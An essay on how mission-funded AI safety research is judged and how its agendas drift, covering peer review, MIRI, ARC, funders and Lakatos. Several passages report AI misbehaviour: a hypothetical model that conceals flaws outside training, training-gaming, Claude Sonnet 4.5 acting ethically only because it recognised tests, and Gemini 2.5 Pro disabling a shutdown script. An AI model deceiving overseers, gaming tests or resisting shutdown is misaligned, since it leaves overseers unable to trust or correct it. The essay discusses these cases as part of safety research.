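# Accountability and drift in AI safety research funded for its mission and not judged by publication

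## What peer review does, and what is missing without it

In peer review, specialists who took no part in a piece of research judge it before a journal or conference accepts it. Most scientists build their careers on work that has passed this review. Some research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is instead mission-funded. Private donors, and lately some government agencies, pay people to help solve a stated problem, whether or not they publish. A group funded this way may spend years on one agenda, a set of linked research problems whose solution it believes would serve the mission. It may post its results on its own website or an online forum without ever sending them to a journal. Its researchers and funders then need another way to learn whether the results are right and whether the work is making progress.

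### What journals and conferences supply

Scientific journals began as a way of settling who had found something first. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) describes how, from the eighteenth century into the twentieth, authors sent journals sealed envelopes that editors opened only at the author's request, for instance when a rival reported the same result. Refereeing by outside specialists became regular practice only after the Second World War, and *Nature* did not adopt it until 1973. Refereeing spread in the United States partly because science faced growing demands for public accountability, including for the money it received.

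The modern system does several jobs at once. Referees look for flaws in the design, reasoning and presentation. Journals differ in standing, so acceptance also gives a paper a rank. The printed version joins an archive where later authors can cite, extend or dispute it, and its date settles who was first. Separate organizations can do these jobs. The mathematics journal *SIGMA*, for example, stores no papers of its own. Its referees examine articles already on a public server, and the journal endorses those that pass.

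In machine learning, conferences carry more weight than journals, and they set deadlines. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors in 2021 had to submit by 28 May, received reviews on 3 August, had a week to reply and learned the decision on 28 September. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers took part that year and that the conference accepted 25.6% of 9,122 submissions. A researcher working toward such a deadline has to finish the argument, write it up for strangers and answer their objections.

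Publication also builds a reputation that outsiders can assess. A foundation officer who cannot follow a proof can still see where it was published and how many later papers cite it. Nielsen, in *Three myths about scientific peer review*, notes that publication came to matter more during the twentieth century in decisions about jobs, tenure, grants and prizes. *Redrawing the frontiers in the age of post-publication review* points out that a journal's standing also rests largely on citations. Citations arrive later than referee reports and come from more people. They show that other researchers found something to use or dispute, which is some evidence of progress, though a much-cited paper can still be wrong.

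### How well it works

NeurIPS has twice measured how reliably its reviewers sort papers. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, sent about 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees and described the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it with 882 papers, and this time the reviewers did not know that a second committee existed. In 2021, when they ran this second experiment, the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 77% expected by chance.

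The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for the talks and other highlighted slots, and only three papers were on both lists. Some of the overall disagreement is harmless, since many papers were borderline. When the organisers allowed for verdicts that a committee had marked as open to change, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But in a companion survey, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better, so there may be no single scale of merit for reviewers to apply.

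Peer review also misses many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three accepted medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The average reviewer found about three of the nine at best. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas or calculations, in machine learning papers that had already passed review. The checker found 3.8 mistakes per paper for NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 for NeurIPS 2025, counting both minor and substantive ones.

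The volume of submissions makes peer review harder. ICML, another leading conference, received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), and the supply of qualified reviewers has not kept up. The detection firm Pangram Labs flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, which *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites as a sign of strain.

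The Scholarly Kitchen's *Validation vs. Filtration and Designation* (2013) argues that critics judge peer review by the wrong job, because it filters and labels research more reliably than it validates it. The NeurIPS results weaken that defence, at least for machine learning, because the committees disagreed about which papers to accept. Horbach and Halffman found only limited evidence that review guarantees accuracy, and no adequate study of whether it picks out relevant work. Peer review still has modest benefits. At fixed dates, people whom the authors did not choose read the work and can reject it, and anyone can later look up what was published.

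### The organisations and their problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the oldest groups to have worked largely without peer review. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. MIRI says that for most of its history it mainly did alignment research, which is technical work on how to build AI systems smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. In 2024 it turned to policy, and alignment research is now a small part of its work.

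MIRI is best known for agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on how an ideal agent should reason and act, meant as groundwork for alignment. One example is the problem of the shutdown button. A machine that gets points for finishing a task gets none once it is off, so its highest-scoring plan may include keeping people away from the button. If the designers also award points for being off, its best plan may be to get the button pressed at once. MIRI's researchers looked for a utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) that would make the machine shut down safely when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press.

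The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that, according to the Longterm Wiki, Paul Christiano founded in 2021. It also does theory, but it starts from the kind of neural networks that companies now train. ARC refers readers to its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for its broader agenda. ELK is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when its ordinary outputs may not show it. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) mentions a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Suppose such a model writes software and reports every flaw it finds during training. Once in use, it finds a flaw but reports that the code is sound. The developers need a method that gets the true report from the model even though its training record looks perfect.

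The main grantmaker discussed here is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Between 2014 and the renaming, it directed more than $4 billion to causes including AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

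### How much of the work is theory, and who pays

Few people work on theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts theory into nine main agendas and estimates staff numbers for eight of them, usually between one and ten people each and between 14 and 73 in total. By comparison, it estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, the adjustment of existing models by training on their outputs. The survey's website, Shallow Review, lists 65 papers under the nine theory agendas, while the whole survey has about 800 links. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and acknowledge that they mostly miss early work that nobody could yet write up as a paper. This omission affects theory more than most areas, so theory's true share is probably somewhat larger.

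The share of work on foundations and strategy has also shrunk, from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history. The early period has only nine events, and the counts depend on what the compiler collected, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Christiano sorts the large majority of current alignment research into work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, work on preventing malicious behaviour, and work on detecting misalignment, and he places ARC outside all three. He runs ARC and was recruiting when he wrote that the safety community undervalues its kind of work, but his description of the field is consistent with the dataset.

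Funding for AI safety in general has grown fast. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists twelve other funders that together expect to give about $850 million in 2026, with some double counting. The *Genealogy* shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful because the dataset counts only itemised grants. These total about $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

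The same funders also support theoretical research. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, employs about three people. ALTER (2026), which pays her salary, reports that the agenda has funding until roughly the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research agency ARIA. Theory may receive larger sums in future. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

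### Four questions

Feedback is any signal, from outside a group or from within it, that could show an agenda to be wrong, stalled or irrelevant. A funder of mission-funded research needs it to answer four questions:

1. Correctness: is the result right?
2. Progress: does the result advance the agenda?
3. Relevance: would success on the agenda serve the mission?
4. Continuation: should the money continue?

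The shut-down button problem shows how correctness, progress and relevance differ. Suppose a researcher proves that some utility function makes a machine indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. A referee who knows the mathematics can check the proof. The same referee can partly judge progress by comparing the result with earlier ones and asking whether it still holds when the machine modifies itself or builds new subsystems, which MIRI counted as part of the problem. Relevance depends on something outside the paper, namely whether the AI systems that companies build will resemble a machine with an explicit utility function. An editor may ask whether a paper will interest other researchers, but that is a much easier test to pass, since a problem can interest a whole field and have no bearing on the safety of any real system.

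Deciding whether to keep funding a group requires comparing its work with everything else the money could buy. Academic science does ask experts to make this comparison; Horbach and Halffman note that the term "peer review" first referred, in the 1960s, to the assessment of grants. But grant panels rely heavily on applicants' reviewed publications, so they lose their main evidence when a group has published little. A lack of success does not settle whether to continue, either. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and at such odds it will usually take years to tell a good bet from a bad one.

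### Accountability and drift

Research is accountable when someone can both judge it against its stated aims and change its funding or direction. A critic on a forum may see exactly what is wrong with a research agenda but have no say over its budget, and a donor who can stop the funding may be unable to read the proofs. In academic science, the publication record loosely connects understanding of the work with power over it.

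Mission-funded research depends on the judgment of a small number of grantmakers. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and the award for Tsimerman's institute came 12 days after the first conversation. The funder defends this pace by arguing that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to play up the staff shortage, but on those figures one person's judgment of a research programme can decide its future.

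Drift is the gradual movement of a research agenda away from what would serve its mission, without a decision to change course or a test that reveals the movement. MIRI's turn to policy in 2024 was not drift, because MIRI announced the decision and said the reason was that alignment research had gone too slowly to succeed in time. A group might drift if it set out to make real AI systems safe to switch off, but studied an idealised agent because nobody can yet prove anything about the real systems. The idealised agent raises a puzzle of its own, and the researchers spend the next two years completing an elegant partial solution to it. Every theorem they prove along the way may be true, and a good journal might have accepted each of them.

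## Why some researchers work on problems that journals and conferences do not reward

Researchers who give up the rewards of publication usually argue that the central difficulty of alignment may appear only in AI systems more capable than today's. They say that research that yields quick, measurable results tends to address easier problems, so a field that hires, funds and publishes on the basis of such results will neglect the central difficulty, even if it produces good papers. Critics dispute each of these claims. They also dispute the inference that, because the problem is neglected, donors should pay a particular group to work on it.

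### A difficulty that present systems may not show

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, described a problem he calls the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that an AI system will at some point become capable in many new areas quite suddenly, and that its abilities will carry over to those areas better than its good behaviour does. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time their instincts led them to do so. Then people became clever enough to invent birth control, and their behaviour no longer fit the criterion that had shaped them.

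In his next post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asked the same question about roughly a dozen proposals. If the plan succeeded on its own terms, would it help keep an AI system pointed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn? He thinks that training AI to be truthful fails this test, because nobody knows how to make even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, survive the turn, and truth is much harder to define than diamond. He thinks ELK fails too. It would train a second component to report what the main system knows, and he expects that component to lose track of the main system's concepts just as the system's abilities start to grow rapidly. John Wentworth's search for "natural abstractions", concepts that any intelligent system would come to share, passes the test, although Soares doubts that it will succeed.

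If Soares is right, experiments on present models reveal little about the part that matters most. Waiting for results would not help either, because he does not expect much more warning evidence than researchers already have. But far more people work on iterative alignment than on theory, and Arb Research lists different assumptions behind their work, including that progress will be generally smooth and that it will be hard for a model to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. If those assumptions hold, tests on present models are a good guide to future ones.

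Soares wrote most of the opposing positions himself, as imaginary dialogues, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. More seriously, he does not describe the sharp left turn in much detail. Christiano replied in 2022 that it was too vague to guide research. He wanted to know what computation the system would be running after the turn, and why a particular method would stop working on it. He could already describe concrete cases in which the alignment methods he knew of failed. Wentworth objected that turning a vague difficulty into concrete cases may be the hardest part of the work. He may be right, but until someone does it, a funder cannot check whether a project addresses the difficulty.

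### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most researchers in his own field, AI safety, work on what is easy instead of what might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. He gets some small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that he has produced something, even though it is hard to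 measure whether his work will matter in the end. If this happens many times, most of the field ends up working on easy problems without anyone having decided that they were the important ones.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that its overseers rely on, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors. She can't see how to begin, so within seconds she retreats to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Wentworth thinks most newcomers lack the technical background to see how to begin. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and encourage them to form their own community.

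The selection story is plausible, and conference deadlines probably strengthen the effect. But Alice, Bob and Carol are illustrations, and Wentworth offers no data on how often real careers follow their paths. He assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, and refers doubters to earlier essays, including Soares's. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One critical reviewer of the post argued that much of what he describes is sensible prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of trainees in the field.

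Wentworth's model applies to theorists too. A mathematician who proves a series of small theorems about idealised agents also has tangible results, and the same reasons as Bob to carry on.

### Christiano's version

Christiano made a more moderate argument when he returned to run ARC in 2026. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Otherwise, he thinks the methods could work in principle, though developers might still apply them badly.

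Christiano's main concern is that the methods would fail together. All the research on how training shapes a model's behaviour could fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, which he calls "training-gaming". Monitoring and controls depend on people recognising malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them, and could all stop working at about the point where people no longer can. Research on detecting misalignment would still be useful, but a developer who detects the problem has to respond with the same training methods and controls. Funding twenty projects of these kinds therefore spreads the risk much less than funding twenty that would fail independently.

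Christiano expects that after a breakdown, people would have months or years to find a replacement, but would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems could help, but their strategic and conceptual work might still be superficial, or people might be unable to check it fast enough to rely on it. He concludes that some researchers should start looking for a replacement now.

This version does not depend on a sharp left turn. Christiano thinks a model that would try to take over a government could be showing the same behaviour as one that tries to hack into a website to raise its score, but in a more capable system. So present models can show what the problem looks like, though he doubts that watching methods fail will suggest how to replace them. He also asks for less than Wentworth does. He thinks most alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a bit of effort for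 fundamentally new methods. The 20–30% is his own judgment, given without a calculation. Even a much lower figure would justify some work on alternatives, but it would not show which one to choose.

### The case for work that others can measure

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the opposing case in their 2022 series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They admitted that conferences and citations are flawed ways to run a science, but argued that machine learning had the best record of solving technical problems in AI and that safety researchers should copy its habits. Machine learning researchers break a distant goal into small problems they can study now, measure their results objectively, and have to convince anonymous reviewers that the work is valuable.

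Hendrycks and Woodside were particularly critical of research that starts by assuming a superintelligence and asks how to prove it safe. Since nobody knows what such a system will look like, researchers get very little feedback and can hardly tell whether they are making progress. The assumption also leads them to overlook useful options, such as building safety in early or having several AI systems keep one another in check. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to lower the probability of disaster step by step, as security engineers do when they make attacks harder without making them impossible. They offered their approach as an addition to existing work, not a replacement for it.

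Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that safety measurements could mislead, because a model that gets better in general will often score better on safety tests too. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing inputs unlike anything in their training data. Researchers could then report progress on safety when they had only built a stronger model. So Hendrycks and Woodside asked researchers to measure general ability as well, and to count only safety gains beyond what the improvement in general ability would usually bring. They singled out training on human preferences as a risk, because people tend to prefer the answers of smarter models.

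*What just happened?* (2026) accuses alignment researchers at the leading AI companies of going wrong in much this way. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI helped develop the method. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger, and it later used the method in ChatGPT. The post argues that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. Christiano, one of those researchers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without the method. The post relies partly on its author's recollections and on guesses about other people's motives, and nobody can test what would have happened without the method. But the method's measurable success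 on real models did not settle whether it had made the world safer.

### What the DeepMind team tested and dropped

A team at Google DeepMind has tested more directly whether measurable progress was leading to useful results. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what happens inside it, and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one recognisable concept, such as danger or a question.

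Researchers training sparse autoencoders had no list of a model's true concepts to check the learned dictionary against, so they measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the model's activations using only a few dictionary entries. These scores improved, but nobody could say how good they had to be for the tool to be useful.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described how the team tried the autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to one of Google's Gemma models and tested them on nearly 4,000 others from different sources. Some test prompts tried to get round a model's refusals with tricks that were absent from the training set. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to repeat an alarming instruction in capital letters. For comparison, the team used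 a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations.

| Detector | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect separation | Nearly perfect (0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing) |
| One dictionary entry | Could not fit them | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 dictionary entries | Fitted them | Worse than the probe |

The team had expected the autoencoders to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Extra training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that the harmless training examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, a difference any detector could have used to tell them apart. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably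 helped the linear probe as well.

One task cannot settle the value of a technique, and Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. In hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have done better. But other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), accepted at ICML, also found no clear advantage over simple methods. It shares two authors with the DeepMind work, so the two results are not fully independent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, and that the gains disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with.

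The DeepMind team then stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool for exploring models and data. Later in 2025 it announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up the aim of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already called that aim probably dead in an interview with Robert Wiblin that year. Each project now needs a "North Star" (a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI) and a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. The team asks whether success on the task would make it more confident of progress toward the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within about two weeks whether an approach is promising.

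*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. Researchers found that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When they altered its activations to weaken this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. According to Nanda, a simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods. Interpretability research had solved a real problem with a current model, but the case also gives some support to people who distrust measurable results, because the model had achieved its perfect score while recognising that it was being tested.

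The change of direction drew criticism from both sides. One commenter argued that people usually cannot predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin would have done badly if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people do not think safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. Hendrycks wrote that he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and that the outcome was foreseeable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that ambitious approaches might still succeed and that some researchers should pursue them, but argues that too many already do, because researchers enjoy open-ended work.

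### From a neglected problem to a particular agenda

The argument from neglect supports having some people work on problems that offer few quick results. It supports any particular group much less, partly because people who accept the argument disagree about which work is central. Soares lists ELK among the plans that assume the hard problem away, while Wentworth uses it as his example of a hard problem that people abandon, so a donor persuaded by both would still not know whether to fund it.

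An important and neglected problem may also be one that nobody can solve yet. Soares thinks that a few researchers supported by MIRI, including Vanessa Kosoy, are working on the right kind of question. But he expected such work to take a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to produce the understanding that alignment requires. He hoped that an early breakthrough or many more researchers might shorten that. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) also argues that few people are working on the core problem, yet doubts ARC's mathematical approach because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment. That record is a reason for caution about theory, but it is weaker evidence for safety than for capabilities, since engineers can see when a model has become more capable but may not see that it is hiding something.

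Researchers can make measurable progress without answering the question that matters. The scores for sparse autoencoders improved for months while the team learned little about whether the technique was useful. Even a good experiment can answer only a smaller question. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This explained the model's behavior and kept people from reading a motive into it. But the incentive in MIRI's shutdown-button problem does not come from confusion, so a clearer prompt would not remove it.

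Theorists could still ask the DeepMind team's question of their own agenda, and say in advance which results would make them more or less confident that it serves its mission. The question was relatively easy to answer for sparse autoencoders, because researchers could test them on a practical task against a simpler method. Most results in agent foundations have no such task or competing method.

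## How a research agenda drifts when tests are weak

Without a practical test like the one that led the DeepMind team to drop sparse autoencoders, an agenda can drift in small steps that each look reasonable to the people taking them. The pressures behind this drift are ordinary and can affect careful, honest researchers.

### Subproblems that replace the original aim

Researchers have to divide a hard problem into smaller ones, and they may never return to the hard one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described this in *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978, first published in 1968). A busy research programme always has puzzles to solve, including some that its own work creates. Lakatos thought that solving them could make researchers forget the original problem and move away from it very fast without noticing.

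Lakatos's example was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an inductive logic, a set of rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Carnap wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised subproblems, and the ones he could not solve raised more. He solved enough of them for the programme to look successful to its supporters, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos was taking sides, since he wanted to overturn the common verdict that Carnap had won a debate with Karl Popper. But his complaint did not depend on Carnap having made a mistake. Carnap's work was careful, precise and excellent by ordinary professional standards, so a referee who checked only the reasoning would have had little to object to.

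The risk of drift grows with the number of steps between the daily work and the mission. Suppose researchers are 80% confident at each step that solving the smaller problem would help with the larger one. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 33% after five steps. The researcher working on the last subproblem may think only about the last step, where confidence is still 80%.

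### Approval in place of usefulness

When researchers can't tell which subproblem would be most useful, they may choose the one that seems likely to give an elegant result or interest their colleagues. Both are sensible guides at first, because elegant results often have wider uses and good colleagues can recognise a deep idea. They become less reliable once people choose problems for the sake of elegance or approval. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about examinations in 1997, said that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a principle known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes reproducible research, applies the principle to academia and predicts that researchers will exploit the metrics that evaluators use.

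A post on the Trial and Error blog describes "salami-slicing", in which researchers split one article into several to raise their publication count. Mission-funded researchers have less reason to do this if nobody counts their papers, but they may still care a great deal about the opinion of the ten or twenty people who understand their work. It is harder for an outsider to correct for this desire for approval than for a publication count, because there is no public record of whose approval a researcher was seeking.

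### Redefining success

A group that misses its aim can also change what counts as success. In mathematics, a new definition may be enough. Lakatos told the history of a conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so the total is four.

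A defender of the conjecture can reply that a hollow solid isn't a proper polyhedron, and exclude the next counterexample in the same way. If this goes on long enough, the conjecture is reduced to the claim that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. Excluding counterexamples can also discard cases that fit the formula. For example, a rule against holes would exclude a cube with a square hole drilled through it, even though the formula still gives two for that solid. The more ambitious response is to look for a relationship that covers every polyhedron, with or without holes.

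A safety research group might promise to design an AI system that people can always shut down. Four years later, it might have a proof that works only for a machine that can't alter its own code, and tell its donors that the real achievement was clarifying the problem. That may be true, and the clarification may be worth paying for. But if the group never named clarification as an aim beforehand, almost any outcome could have counted as a success, so the donors have learned little from this one.

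### Who stays, and what they have already spent

People who find an agenda convincing are more likely to donate to it or apply to work on it, and people who lose confidence are more likely to leave. If 100 capable people look at an agenda and ten find it promising, a group that hires all ten will be unanimous, even though the other 90 were unconvinced. Confidence within the group can then rise without any new evidence, as doubters leave. Hiring and giving usually work this way, but how strong the effect is in any particular group is a separate question. A newcomer's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems if the group would not have hired someone who disagreed.

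Past investment in a project may make it harder to stop. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment in which business students divided research money between parts of a company. Students who had made an earlier choice that turned out badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. Staw and others reported this effect, called escalation of commitment, again in later experiments. However, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which tracks replications of the study, lists a mixed result from 2022 and a failure from 2021. In the failed replication, the 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects.

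Past spending does not always stop a group from changing direction. MIRI and ARC have both done so openly after years of work. Continuing can also be sensible, since a team that has spent five years learning a subject can do the sixth year's work for less money than a new team could. But the earlier spending matters only if it makes future work cheaper or more likely to succeed. A funder can check this by asking whether a donor with no history in the project would fund it on the present evidence.

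### Drift or justified revision

Researchers should sometimes change their agenda when they learn something, so a change is not in itself a sign of drift. Lakatos called such a change a "problemshift". In a progressive problemshift, researchers solve a more interesting problem than the one they set out to solve. In a degenerating one, they solve a less interesting problem, or at worst only problems they created along the way.

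Lakatos later developed a stricter version for empirical science. A research programme has a "hard core" of central claims that its members will not give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain known facts, or if the new predictions fail. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos gave the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, which it did on time, after both men had died. By contrast, Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, and when living standards rose, they devised a theory of imperialism to explain why.

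Agent foundations has nothing like a comet's return to predict, so Lakatos's earlier version fits it better. But in mission-funded research, the new problem should matter at least as much to the mission as the old one, however interesting it is. Several kinds of evidence can still help distinguish revision from drift in a mathematical agenda.

The assumptions behind successive theorems can help show whether a research agenda is drifting. If a group first proves that a machine will accept shutdown provided it can't modify itself, and later removes that condition, the result covers more cases. But if each new theorem needs another special condition, the group may be protecting its claim by excluding counterexamples, as defenders of Euler's polyhedron formula did. Temporary restrictions are normal in mathematics, so the direction over several years matters more than any single paper.

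Stronger evidence comes from a result that solves a problem it was not designed for. Lakatos at first counted only previously unknown facts as novel. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact also counts if no rival programme predicts it and researchers did not devise the programme's hard core to explain it. For decades, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein designed general relativity to solve other problems, and the correct shift followed from it. Similarly, a definition of rational agency built for one puzzle would gain support if it resolved an older puzzle without further adjustment.

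Use of a programme's ideas by outsiders is also some evidence in its favour. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) argues that, even without direct experimental support, a theory's other virtues can make it more credible, and perhaps more deserving of money than its competitors. It objects that Lakatos's criterion would class almost all research on quantum gravity as degenerating, including programmes whose ideas have succeeded in mathematics or computing. This is a fair objection for a programme that aims to understand nature. For a safety agenda, success in another branch of mathematics is good evidence that the ideas are deep, but much weaker evidence that they will make an AI system safer. A prediction about how a small trained network behaves would be more relevant.

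### How long to wait

Lakatos set no time limit for judging a research programme. He thought that new programmes could need decades before they made successful predictions, and that a degenerating one could recover. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend asked why researchers should not always "wait a bit longer". Funders who cut off degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, but if they don't cut them off, Lakatos's criterion seems to have no practical effect.

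In a reply reprinted in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos said that he was judging programmes, not telling researchers what to do, and that they could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they did not deny its poor record. But he said research foundations should refuse to fund such a programme, though he admitted that these decisions would need common sense. A verdict from his own school illustrates the risk. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with the rival hereditarian programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people scored far higher than their parents or grandparents had, a difference that heredity could not explain.

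In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) adds a third category to progressing and degenerating research programmes. A programme is "stagnant" if outside constraints prevent the tests that would show which of the two it is. His main examples come from fundamental physics. He does not excuse a shortage of theoretical ideas in the same way, because he thinks nothing outside a programme seriously prevents its members from developing new theories. For research on AI systems that do not exist yet, a lack of tests on such systems is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the agenda. A lack of progress on the group's own mathematical problems is stronger evidence, though how strong depends on how often a good agenda would be expected to make visible progress.

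Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that it would eventually serve its mission. A sound agenda produces a visible milestone in 15% of years, and an unsound one in 5%. Out of 1,000 such agendas, 100 are sound, and about 44 of those would have no milestone after five years (100 × 0.85⁵). Of the 900 unsound ones, about 696 would have none (900 × 0.95⁵). An agenda with no milestone after five years therefore has a 44 in 740 chance of being sound, or about 6%. A donor who thought the agenda was worth funding at 10% may well still think so at 6%. The chance would not fall below 1% until 22 years had passed without a milestone.

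If a sound agenda would instead produce a milestone in 60% of years, with everything else unchanged, only about one of the 100 sound agendas would go five years without one, compared with the same 696 unsound agendas. The chance that the agenda is sound falls to about 0.15%, and the case for funding it almost disappears. A lack of milestones is informative only if a sound agenda would probably have produced visible ones by then.

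The same reasoning applies to good news. In the first version of the example, a milestone in the first year would raise the chance that the agenda is sound from 10% to 25%. But if the group counts any new theorem as a milestone, and sound and unsound agendas both produce one in 90% of years, the estimate stays the same whether or not the group produces a theorem.

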